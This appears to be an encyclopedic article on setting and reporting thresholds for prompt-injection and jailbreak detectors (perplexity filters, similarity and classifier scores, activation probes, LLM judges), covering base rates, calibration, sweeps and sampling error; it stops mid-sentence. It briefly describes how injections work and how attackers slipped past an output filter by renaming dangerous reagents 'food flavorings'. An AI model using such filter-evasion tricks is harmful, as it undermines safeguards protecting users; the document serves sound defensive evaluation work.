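# Threshold sensitivity analysis for anomaly and semantic detectors in LLM security

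## Detector scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Threshold sensitivity analysis measures how a detector's errors change as its cut-off moves. In the security of large language models (LLMs), these detectors are filters that developers place around a model to catch hostile inputs. A filter gives each input a numerical score and blocks or flags the input when the score reaches a fixed value, the threshold. In most systems, a higher score means a more suspicious input, so lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more legitimate requests. Despite this trade-off, papers and product documentation often give the threshold with little or no justification.

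Most of the attacks are prompt injections or jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, so that the model abandons the task its developer set. The text may be the user's own message (direct injection) or a web page, email or tool output that the model processes (indirect injection). A jailbreak gets a model to drop its safety rules and produce harmful content. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a software-security foundation's list of risks for LLM applications, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separate. In *PromptShield*'s example of an injection, a planted sentence makes a summarising tool print "Injected.", which breaks no safety rule. The choice of definition affects every error rate because it determines which inputs count as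 attacks. Under *PromptShield*'s definition, a request for toxic content with no injection in it is benign, so a detector that flags it has made a mistake.

### Where detectors sit and what they measure

A detector can check a model's input, its output or its internal state. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic replaced separate input and output filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the output together with the prompt. Attackers had got past the output filter by having the model call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless without the prompt.

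Anomaly detectors flag inputs that are unlike ordinary ones, and their usual score for text is perplexity. A language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a text has a perplexity of 20 if every token has probability 1/20. Gibberish strings found by automated search to bypass a model's safeguards score very high, but attacks in fluent English do not. Perplexity has no upper limit. Its value also depends on which language model computes it, so a threshold is nearly meaningless unless that model is named.

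Semantic detectors score inputs by their meaning. One kind compares each input with a library of known attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a procedure in which adversarial prompts are collected, converted into embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning) and stored. Each new prompt is then encoded with the same encoder and flagged if its embedding is close enough to a stored one. The score is typically cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. If the score is Euclidean distance instead, a *low* number is suspicious.

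The other kind of semantic detector is a classifier trained on labelled attacks and legitimate inputs. It computes a raw number z, the logit, and maps it to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The result looks like a probability of attack. Meta's Prompt Guard models are classifiers of this kind, as is the detector that Jacob and colleagues trained. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) combines the two approaches. A compact model produces an embedding, a light classifier scores it, and a separate module applies the threshold.

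Activation probes use the protected model's own activations to detect suspicious inputs or outputs. An LLM produces a vector of activations for every token it processes, and a linear probe multiplies that vector by learned weights and adds a constant. The simplest version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the resulting values over all tokens, applies the sigmoid and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold τ. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their probe runs during generation and smooths its score over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd token cannot cause a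 whole conversation to be flagged.

Finally, a developer can use another LLM to judge the input. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, prompted GPT-5.5 for an attack probability, a yes-or-no decision and a short rationale. The model generates this probability as text, and Lan and colleagues caution that it is not equivalent to one derived from token likelihoods. GPT-5.5 was also slow, taking 3.9 seconds per input on average, against 44 milliseconds for the larger of the two Prompt Guard models they ran.

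### Error rates, base rate and precision

A threshold turns any detector score into a decision, which can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a legitimate input that the detector flags, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. An operating point is the TPR and FPR at one threshold on one data set. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never raises one. The operating points at all thresholds form the ROC curve for that data set.

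Both rates describe what happens *within* a class, so neither depends on how common attacks are. An operator who has to live with the detector also needs to know its precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, and precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that consists of attacks:

precision = TPR × base rate / (TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

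For example, a detector with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 3% screens 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks (a base rate of 0.1%).

| | Attacks | Legitimate requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 85 | 2,997 | 3,082 |
| Allowed | 15 | 96,903 | 96,918 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 85/3,082, or about 2.8%. The system rejects about 35 legitimate requests for every attack it stops. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and legitimate inputs, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 96.6%, so precision on a balanced benchmark is almost useless for predicting precision in deployment.

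A better TPR hardly helps: if the detector caught all 100 attacks, precision would rise only to 3.2%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% while keeping the TPR at 85% would bring it to 46%. (In practice the TPR would not stay at 85% if the operator got there by raising the threshold. How far it falls differs from detector to detector.)

Precision depends on the base rate of attacks, which operators seldom know. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through a similar example for defences against deception, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, precision is 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack, but 8.3% if one in a thousand is.

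### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the formula to systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small hypothetical installation that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping every ten records into one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive, so the base rate is fifty times lower than in the example above.

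Axelsson's "Bayesian detection rate" is the same as precision. A detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic TPR of 70%, the same FPR gives a precision of 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the installation gets about 100 false alarms a day and a precision of around 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system much more than the ability to recognise intrusions. When he compared published results with his requirement, the anomaly detectors missed it by orders of magnitude, while some of the detectors that matched known attack patterns came close.

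Axelsson acknowledged that his numbers were assumptions. He also argued that the installation's only security officer would learn to ignore alarms if most of them were false. He based this on studies of plant operators because he had found no experiments on intrusion detection. This argument applies only to LLM systems where a person reviews what the detector flags. When a filter blocks requests automatically, the arithmetic is the same, but the burden of false alarms falls on the users whose requests it refuses.

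Jacob and colleagues applied the argument to prompt injection. They distinguish a detector that an application developer runs on the application's own traffic from one that a model provider runs on all of its traffic. The provider's traffic includes enormous numbers of ordinary chat messages, which carry little or no injection risk because users are unlikely to attack themselves. The provider therefore faces a lower base rate, and a threshold that suits one application may be far too low for the provider. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any provider would welcome a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use, and they evaluate detectors at FPRs of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) makes the same argument about agents, LLM systems that call tools and read the results. If a detector screens every tool output, nearly all the outputs it screens are clean. *PIDS-Bench*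 (2026) also reports that precision collapses at realistic base rates.

Production figures suggest that providers work in this range. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues considered part of the reason it was hard to deploy. The newer system flagged 0.05%. Both figures are shares of all traffic, including attacks, but they should be close to the FPR because attacks are rare.

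How much precision an operator needs depends on what happens after a flag, so a very low FPR isn't always necessary. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a callback before a large money transfer, which can justify many more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. Injection probes often trigger a slower second check instead of blocking anything, but Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that each false alarm still leads to an unnecessary check.

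### Why 0.5 is not a natural threshold

Classifiers, probes and LLM judges return scores between 0 and 1, and the common default is to block at 0.5. This threshold comes from ordinary classification, where the program picks whichever class has the higher probability. Jacob and colleagues object that it treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that an input is an attack, C_FP the cost of blocking a legitimate input and C_FN the cost of missing an attack. Blocking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, that is, when p exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). This threshold is 0.5 only if the two costs are equal. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, a ratio that Lan and colleagues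 use for illustration, the threshold is about 0.01. If a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss, it is about 0.91.

The rule also requires p to be the true probability in the traffic at hand, and a detector's output rarely is. Jacob and colleagues trained their detector on roughly 10,000 benign inputs and 10,000 attacks. If a detector's outputs perfectly matched the frequencies in such a balanced mix, an output of 0.5 would mean only that the input is as typical of attacks as of legitimate text. Where one request in a thousand is an attack, Bayes' theorem gives an input with that output a 0.1% probability of being an attack. The output would have to reach 0.999 before an attack was as likely as not.

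Error rates at a threshold of 0.5 vary widely with the detector and its training data. On the 47,611 test inputs that Lan and colleagues used, the LLM judge missed 17.1% of attacks and flagged 13.0% of benign inputs, while Jev, a commercial model trained to give reliable probabilities, missed 64.9% and flagged 4.8%. When Kale and Vishwanath kept the default threshold and changed only the training data of their probes, false alarms on injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model.

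Even document length can change the operating point. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) cuts a document into N windows, scores each and flags the document if any window reaches the threshold. If the windows are independent and each has an FPR of p, the document's FPR is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, a 2,000-word text with 402 windows has an FPR of 98%. Neighbouring windows probably err together, so the true figure would be lower, but it should still rise with document length.

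### Calibration is a separate matter

A detector is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies: of the inputs it scores at 0.9, nine in ten are attacks. A common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one constant T, fitted on held-out data, before applying the sigmoid. This makes extreme probabilities milder (or mild ones more extreme), but it doesn't move any input across 0.5, because each logit keeps its sign. It also preserves the order of the inputs, so every threshold on the new scale has a counterpart on the old one with the same TPR and FPR.

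In Lan and colleagues' results for the larger Prompt Guard model, temperature scaling cut expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, from 0.821 to 0.571. The average attack probability the model gave to missed attacks rose from 0.011 to 0.287. But at a threshold of 0.5, it missed the same 39,119 attacks before and after scaling.

A calibrated detector can still have a bad threshold. Lan and colleagues also temperature-scaled their LLM judge, then set its threshold at 0.0527 to miss as few attacks as possible. On the data used to set the threshold, the judge missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of benign inputs. Calibration also holds only for a given mix of inputs. Attacks made up 88.2% of the test set, and Lan and colleagues warn against applying its calibration figures to real deployments.

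An operator can hold the FPR to 1% by scoring a representative sample of legitimate inputs and setting the threshold at the value that only 1% of them reach. This works with a perplexity or a cosine similarity, neither of which is a probability. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, argue that a safeguard with a strict limit on false positives needs well-calibrated probabilities, so that a chosen threshold reliably gives the intended operating point. That claim seems too strong, but calibration does matter when the threshold comes from costs, as under Elkan's rule, or when someone reads a fixed score such as 0.9 as a probability.

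## How to run a threshold sweep and report it

A threshold sweep computes a detector's TPR and FPR at every possible threshold instead of a single chosen one.

1. Divide the labelled prompts into training, validation and test sets before doing anything else with them. Keep all versions of one prompt in the same set.
2. Train the detector on the training set. (A ready-made detector skips this step.)
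3. Run the detector on the validation set and save the raw score and the label of every prompt.
4. Sort the validation prompts from the highest score to the lowest.
5. Go down the list. At each distinct score, count the attacks and the legitimate prompts with that score or a higher one, and divide by the total number of attacks and of legitimate prompts. This gives the TPR and FPR with the threshold at that score.
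6. Choose a threshold from these operating points.
7. Freeze the threshold and run the detector on the test set.
8. Report the TPR and FPR at the frozen threshold, with the counts behind them, together with the whole curve for the test set.

The only thresholds that matter in step 5 are the scores in the data, because all thresholds between two neighbouring scores flag the same prompts. Prompts with equal scores have to enter the count together, since no threshold can separate them. If all n scores differ, the sweep gives n operating points, plus the one at which the detector flags nothing.

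Step 3 is less straightforward when the detector is a language model that answers with a word instead of a score. Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", which is already a decision. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses the probability the model gave to its first word as the score if that word was "unsafe", and one minus that probability if it was "safe". *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of "unsafe" by the sum of the probabilities of both words. Either score can be used in a sweep.

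Saving logits or log-probabilities is safer than saving rounded probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.99997 both round to 1.00 at two decimals, although their logits are about 7.0 and 10.4. Saved scores also let other people redo the sweep. *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, OpenAI's manual for testing the safety checks in its Guardrails package, describes a benchmark mode that saves a result for every item and plots the ROC curves.

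### Splitting the data

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. In 73% of them they found at least some data snooping, which means that a detector's developers used information they would not have in practice. A common form is computing word weights or embeddings over the whole data set before splitting it. Arp and colleagues recommend splitting early and storing the test data separately until the final evaluation. They also warn against training on attacks newer than those in the test set, because a deployed detector could not have learned from attacks that had not yet happened.

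Another problem with prompt data is that many attacks are versions of one another. People share jailbreak templates and swap in new requests, and researchers enlarge their data sets with paraphrases. Chu and colleagues, for example, had a language model write three unsafe variants of each of 882 safe prompts, and human annotators kept 633 of the results. If variants of the same prompt appear in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures whether the detector recognises prompts similar to those it was trained on. Splitting a large data set at random, row by row, makes this overlap almost certain.

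The remedy is to label every prompt with its family, such as its template or the seed prompt it came from, and to assign each family to a single set. Removing duplicates isn't enough. Akinrele and Gowda normalised their texts and compared the normalised forms to find repeats across their data sets, which catches copies that differ in spacing or character encoding but misses paraphrases.

### An invented example

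Suppose a validation set has 1,000 legitimate prompts and 200 attacks. All the numbers in this example are invented. A full sweep could test up to 1,200 thresholds, but the table shows only four. The second-to-last column gives precision on the validation set, where one prompt in six is an attack, and the last column gives precision on traffic where one request in a thousand is an attack.

| Threshold | Legitimate prompts flagged | FPR | Attacks flagged | TPR | Precision in this set | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
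|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.2% | 70 | 35% | 97.2% | 14.9% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1.0% | 130 | 65% | 92.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 3.0% | 170 | 85% | 85.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 80 | 8.0% | 190 | 95% | 70.4% | 1.2% |

The ROC curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and climbs steeply. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 60 more attacks and flags 8 more legitimate prompts. Lowering it to 0.5 catches another 40 attacks and flags another 20 legitimate prompts, while lowering it to 0.3 catches only 20 more attacks and flags 50 more legitimate prompts. After that the curve is almost flat, because the last ten attacks score below 0.3, mixed in with 920 legitimate prompts.

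The best of these points depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the rule for choosing. If the operator has set an FPR limit of 1% in advance, the threshold is 0.7. The operator freezes it and runs the detector on a test set of the same size, where it flags 14 legitimate prompts and 126 attacks. The operator then reports an FPR of 1.4% and a TPR of 63%. Raising the threshold to 0.72 after seeing the 1.4% and reporting the new figures would be a mistake, because the operator would then have used the test set to choose the threshold.

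### Why choosing on the test data flatters the result

Arp and colleagues count setting a threshold on test data as a form of "biased parameter selection", one of ten pitfalls in their paper. Scores in any finite sample have accidental gaps and clusters that will be different in new data, and picking the best-looking threshold takes advantage of them.

Choosing a threshold on the test set to meet an FPR budget makes the measured FPR lower than the FPR to expect on new prompts. Suppose the test set has 100 legitimate prompts and the budget is 1%. The tester lowers the threshold until just before the detector flags a second legitimate prompt, so the measured FPR is 1%. If all scores differ, the score of a new legitimate prompt from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 slots above, between and below the 100 existing scores. Two of those slots are above the threshold, so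 the expected FPR on new prompts is 2/101, or about 2%, twice the reported figure. With 1,000 legitimate prompts and ten allowed false positives, the expected FPR is 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. The bias is largest in small test sets, which are common in LLM security.

A threshold chosen on validation data has the same bias, but testing on separate data then exposes it, so this pitfall is unusually easy to avoid. Arp and colleagues write that strictly separating the data is enough, and 62% of the authors who answered their survey agreed that the pitfall is easy to prevent. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

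Akinrele and Gowda followed the procedure for their main results. They scanned candidate thresholds on validation scores, chose the one with the highest macro-F1 (an average over both classes that balances precision and recall), and froze it before testing. They also report the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, which they read off each test set's ROC curve. This method is standard and fair for comparing detectors, but it means that the threshold behind each figure comes from the test data. An operator who set a threshold for a 1% FPR on other data would get a different FPR and therefore a different TPR.

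### Curves and summary figures

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes a sweep in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt, with ties counting as half. A detector with random scores gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Connecting the example's four points and the plot's corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.961.

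That AUC is high, but 93% of the area comes from FPRs above 8%, where no operator would run the detector. A worse detector can even have a higher AUC. For example, a detector might give its 20 highest scores to legitimate prompts, such as questions *about* prompt injection, and rank 99% of the attacks directly below them. Its AUC would be about 0.975, but it would catch no attacks at an FPR of 1%. In general, a detector can have an AUC of up to 0.99 and still have a TPR of zero at 1% FPR.

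Partial AUC deals with this by counting only the area up to a chosen FPR. Arp and colleagues recommend such bounded values, along with curves that stop at a tolerable FPR. Dividing the partial area by the width of the FPR range gives the average TPR over that range. In the example, the partial AUC up to 1% FPR is 0.00435 out of a possible 0.01, so the average TPR is 43.5%.

Reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR is simpler still, and it is the easiest figure to use for an operator with a limit on false positives. Chegini and colleagues define it as the recall that remains after tightening the threshold until the FPR is no higher than the target. Their results show that a detector with high recall at the default threshold can miss most unsafe text at a low FPR. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect unsafe text, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. At a threshold of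 0.5, its average recall over nine data sets was 76.9%, with an FPR of 15.3%. Recall fell to 46.0% at an FPR of 5%, 32.2% at 3%, and 13.8% at 1%. On XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, the model caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at the default threshold and none at 1% FPR.

A precision-recall curve plots precision, rather than the FPR, against the TPR, so it reflects how rare attacks are, which a ROC curve does not. In an artificial example by Arp and colleagues with one attack for every 100 legitimate inputs, a detector looks nearly perfect on the ROC curve although about half of its alarms are false.

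Precision depends on the base rate, so precision-recall curves do too, and the two precision columns in the invented example would give entirely different curves. The area under the curve also depends on the base rate, because random scores get an area equal to the share of attacks in the data. In one of Akinrele and Gowda's test sets, 109 of 149 prompts are attacks, so random scores would get about 0.73. That makes the 0.954 from a classifier based on word frequencies less impressive than it looks (its ROC AUC was 0.896). Chu and colleagues built their test set with 20% unsafe prompts, although only 7.18% of their data pool was unsafe. Papers should therefore also give the TPR and FPR, so that readers can redraw the curve for another base rate.

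A ROC curve on linear axes also wastes nearly all of its space. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, the example's four points lie 0.2, 1, 3 and 8 millimetres from the left edge. A logarithmic FPR axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same width as the range from 10% to 100%. If the axis runs from 0.1% to 100%, the same points lie at 10, 33, 49 and 63 millimetres, and a reader can tell detectors apart at low FPRs. A logarithmic axis cannot include zero, so a sensible starting point is one divided by the number of legitimate prompts tested, which is the smallest nonzero FPR the test can measure.

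Comparing even well-chosen figures is misleading when they were produced by different methods. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library of guardrails, treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same data set revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. Under that rule, an F1 score at the best possible threshold isn't comparable to one at a threshold of 0.5, though papers on detectors often present such scores side by side.

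### Sampling error

Every rate in a sweep is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and low FPRs rest on very few events. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty. If the detector flags a share p of n prompts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Ten false positives in 1,000 legitimate prompts give an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the FPR. For the example's threshold of 0.7, with the TPR held at 65% and a base rate of 0.1%, that range of FPRs gives a precision between 3.4% and 10.7%. The 14 false positives in the invented test set give an interval of 0.8% to 2.3%, so the FPR may have exceeded the 1% budget by chance. The TPR is also uncertain, since detecting 130 of 200 attacks gives an interval of 58% to 71%.

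A detector that produces no false positives in a test may still have a nonzero FPR. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing none in n legitimate prompts is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Zero false positives on 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with an FPR of up to about 0.3%. To support a claim that the FPR is at most 0.1%, a tester needs around 3,000 legitimate prompts with no false positives. The strictest level at which Jacob and colleagues evaluated their detectors was 0.05%, which requires around 6,000.

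Many published test sets are far too small for the figures authors report from them. In Akinrele and Gowda's study, the test set with 109 attacks has only 40 legitimate prompts, so a 1% FPR would mean 0.4 false positives. The TPR "at 1% FPR" on that set is therefore the TPR with no false positives, or an interpolation between none and one. Even with no false positives, the true FPR could be as high as 7.5% by the 3/n rule.

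*TWGuard* has a larger test set but a similar problem. About 532 of its 665 prompts are safe, so the reported FPR of 0.002 is one false positive, with a Wilson interval of 0.03% to 1.1%. Qwen3Guard, the competing model with the best detection score, flagged 21 of the same safe prompts in its strict setting (Wilson interval 2.6% to 6.0%), so TWGuard's lower FPR is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Chu and colleagues also report that training on a natural mix of safe and unsafe prompts, rather than a balanced mix, cut the FPR from 0.009 to 0.002. That is a drop from five false positives to one, which could easily be due to chance.

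These intervals assume that prompts are independent, but paraphrases of the same prompt are not. Suppose the 200 attacks in the example are 20 templates with ten versions each, and the detector's results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 attacks carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval for the TPR then widens from 58–71% to roughly 49–78%.

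In practice nobody knows the correlation, but the bootstrap doesn't require it. The tester randomly draws as many families as the original set contains, with replacement, and keeps every prompt in each family drawn. They then recompute the TPR and FPR, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. For a TPR at a fixed FPR, the tester has to find a new threshold in each repetition, because the threshold depends on which legitimate prompts are in the sample. The bootstrap fails when there are no false positives, because every resample will also have none and the FPR interval will shrink to zero. The 3/n rule still works in that case, with n as the number of families if the prompts are closely related.

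None of this accounts for retraining. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the detector can vary between runs. Akinrele and Gowda trained each of their models on three random divisions of the same data and tested the results on a fixed set of 339 attacks and 339 hard-benign prompts (legitimate prompts that resemble attacks). For DeBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier, the TPR at 5% FPR averaged 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 36.9 percentage points between runs. The ordinary standard error for a rate of 60% measured on 339 attacks is only 2.7 points, so an interval from any single run would have been far too narrow to reflect this variation.

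The training prompts changed between those runs, so random seeds alone would presumably cause a smaller spread. Three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. With results that far apart, it's better to report every run's result than a mean. The threshold chosen on validation data can also change between runs. A spread of zero doesn't show that a result is precise. Akinrele and Gowda report zero spread for a ready-made detector on this test set because they ran the same model with the same threshold on the same prompts three times.

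### Scores too coarse for a sweep

A sweep can find only the operating points that the detector's scores produce. Suppose an LLM judge gives its top score of 1.0 to 80% of attacks and 1.5% of legitimate prompts. A threshold of 1.0 gives an FPR of 1.5%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. With an FPR limit of 1%, the highest achievable TPR is therefore zero. Software that draws a straight line between the two points would report 53%. An operator could reach that TPR only by blocking a random two-thirds of the prompts that score 1.0.

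Something similar may explain a strange row in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*. The page describes a check that uses a language model to decide whether an agent's tool calls, and the data they return, fit the user's request. The model returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold (0.7 in the sample configuration). OpenAI tested six models on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them containing misaligned actions. The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, had an AUC of 0.993 and a recall of 0.986 at 1% FPR. The smallest, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUC of 0.943 but a recall of 0.000 at the same FPR.

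OpenAI doesn't explain why recall is zero at 1% FPR. The same row gives a precision of 0.982 at a recall of 0.80, which on a balanced set implies an FPR of about 1.5%, or seven or eight legitimate conversations. Recall therefore falls from about 80% to zero as the permitted FPR goes from 1.5% to 1%. Tied scores may explain the drop, since the model could be giving the same top confidence to most attacks and a handful of legitimate conversations. The zero could also arise without ties if a few legitimate conversations scored above every attack, and the evaluation tool's manual doesn't specify how the program computes recall at 1% FPR. Counting the distinct confidence values in the saved results would show whether ties are the cause.

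A second OpenAI table, for jailbreaks spread over several turns, is odder. On 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, gpt-5-mini had an AUC of 0.813 and again a recall of 0.000 at 1% FPR. Its precision was 0.832 at recalls of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, which suggests that one step of the threshold takes recall from below 80% to at least 95%. Ties at the top score can't fully explain these results. A precision of 0.832 at that recall puts the FPR at around 19–20%, and if all the conversations flagged at that threshold shared the top score, the AUC would be at least 0.86. The actual AUC is lower, which implies that many legitimate conversations scored above most of the attacks. One possible cause is that the model sometimes stated its confidence in its own verdict, so that a conversation it considered harmless got a high number, but OpenAI's table isn't enough to confirm this.

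Models that reason before answering can produce coarse scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes a chain of thought and then a verdict. Na used the probability of the verdict word as the score and found 99.8% of scores at zero or one. At an FPR of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, which Na attributes to the polarised scores. Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, computes a graded probability in a single pass without reasoning. The passage consulted gives no recall for ResponseGuard at the same FPR, so it doesn't show how much recall a graded score would recover.

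Chegini and colleagues did make that comparison. Their Llama-based safety detector had an average recall of 40.0% at 1% FPR when it answered directly, compared with 13.8% when it reasoned first. To see why, they interrupted the reasoning after every token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. Averaged over false positives, the probability rose steadily as the model reasoned, so false positives ended up with nearly the same scores as correct detections. Reasoning did improve accuracy at the default threshold, so reporting only accuracy would hide the drop in recall at 1% FPR.

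Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked worse than reading token probabilities, and had zero recall at 1% FPR on several data sets. Combining the scores from runs with and without reasoning recovered most of the advantages of both, but requires running the model twice.

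## The rules used to choose a threshold

A sweep lists the operating points a detector can have, and an operator still needs a rule for choosing one. The common rules disagree. On the invented example above, with its 1,000 legitimate prompts and 200 attacks, they lead to very different thresholds:

| Rule | What the operator has to supply | Threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | Nothing | 0.5 |
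| Maximum F1 | Labelled attacks and legitimate prompts | 0.5 |
| Maximum Youden index | Labelled attacks and legitimate prompts | 0.3 |
| No missed attacks | Labelled attacks | Below 0.3 |
| FPR of at most 1% | Legitimate prompts | 0.7 |
| Minimum expected cost | Labelled prompts of both kinds, a base rate and two costs | Any of the four, depending on the costs |

(Developers sometimes take a threshold from statistics of known attacks instead, as NVIDIA did for the perplexity filters in its NeMo Guardrails toolkit.)

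### The default of 0.5

A threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected loss only if scores are true probabilities and both kinds of error are equally harmful.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested the default threshold of 0.5 on a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures. They computed scores from the probabilities each model gave the words "safe" and "unsafe", then varied the threshold for three models. For two of them, the fine-tuned guards ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. They conclude that a fixed threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice and may make guards look worse than they are.

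The third model, Gemma-3-it 27B, is a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard. It tended to flag too much, and its results hardly changed with the threshold. Most of its scores must therefore lie near zero or one, so an operator can't fix the over-flagging by moving the threshold.

### Maximum F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is

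F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A missed attack lowers F1 more than a false alarm does, because it reduces TP as well as adding to FN. Precision depends on the base rate, so the threshold with the highest F1 does too. In the invented example, the TPR and FPR at each threshold stay the same while the share of attacks changes:

| Threshold | F1, half attacks | F1, one in six | F1, one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
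| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

The threshold with the best F1 is 0.3 on a balanced set, 0.5 on the validation set and 0.9 in traffic where one request in a thousand is an attack. Using the balanced set's threshold in that traffic would produce about 84 false alarms for every attack caught.

Maximising F1 also leads to thresholds below 0.5. The denominator above equals the number of flagged inputs plus the number of attacks. Flagging one more input that has probability p of being an attack adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is therefore half the highest achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5.

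So a peak below 0.5 is unsurprising, but a peak near 0.1 means the guards' scores must have understated the probability of harm. If the scores had been calibrated on the benchmark, the best F1 would have been only about 0.2. Two of the benchmark's three parts are balanced, and on balanced data a guard that flags everything already gets 0.67. LlamaGuard's other errors fit this explanation. When both the prompt and the response were harmful, it labelled both as safe 25% of the time.

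These results don't show that 0.1 is a good threshold for real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer. The peak could also move if "sensitive" items, on which the annotators had no clear majority, were labeled differently. Tasawong and colleagues counted them as safe among prompts but as harmful among responses.

### The Youden index and the zero-miss threshold

The Youden index is J = TPR − FPR. The threshold that maximizes J is where the ROC curve is highest above the diagonal that random scores would produce. Neither rate depends on the share of attacks, so this threshold is the same for any class mix, unlike the one that maximizes F1.

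But J gives a percentage point of FPR the same weight as a percentage point of TPR. If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, one point of TPR is one attack and one point of FPR is 999 legitimate requests. Maximising J is therefore right only if a missed attack is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm. In the invented example, J is 0.87 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.82 at 0.5, so maximising J gives a threshold of 0.3, where the FPR is 8%.

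The zero-miss rule sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known attack. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied it alongside the Youden index to three toxicity classifiers that they had trained. They appear to have set and scored both thresholds on the same 100 harmful and 100 benign texts. Their precision and recall figures imply these FPRs:

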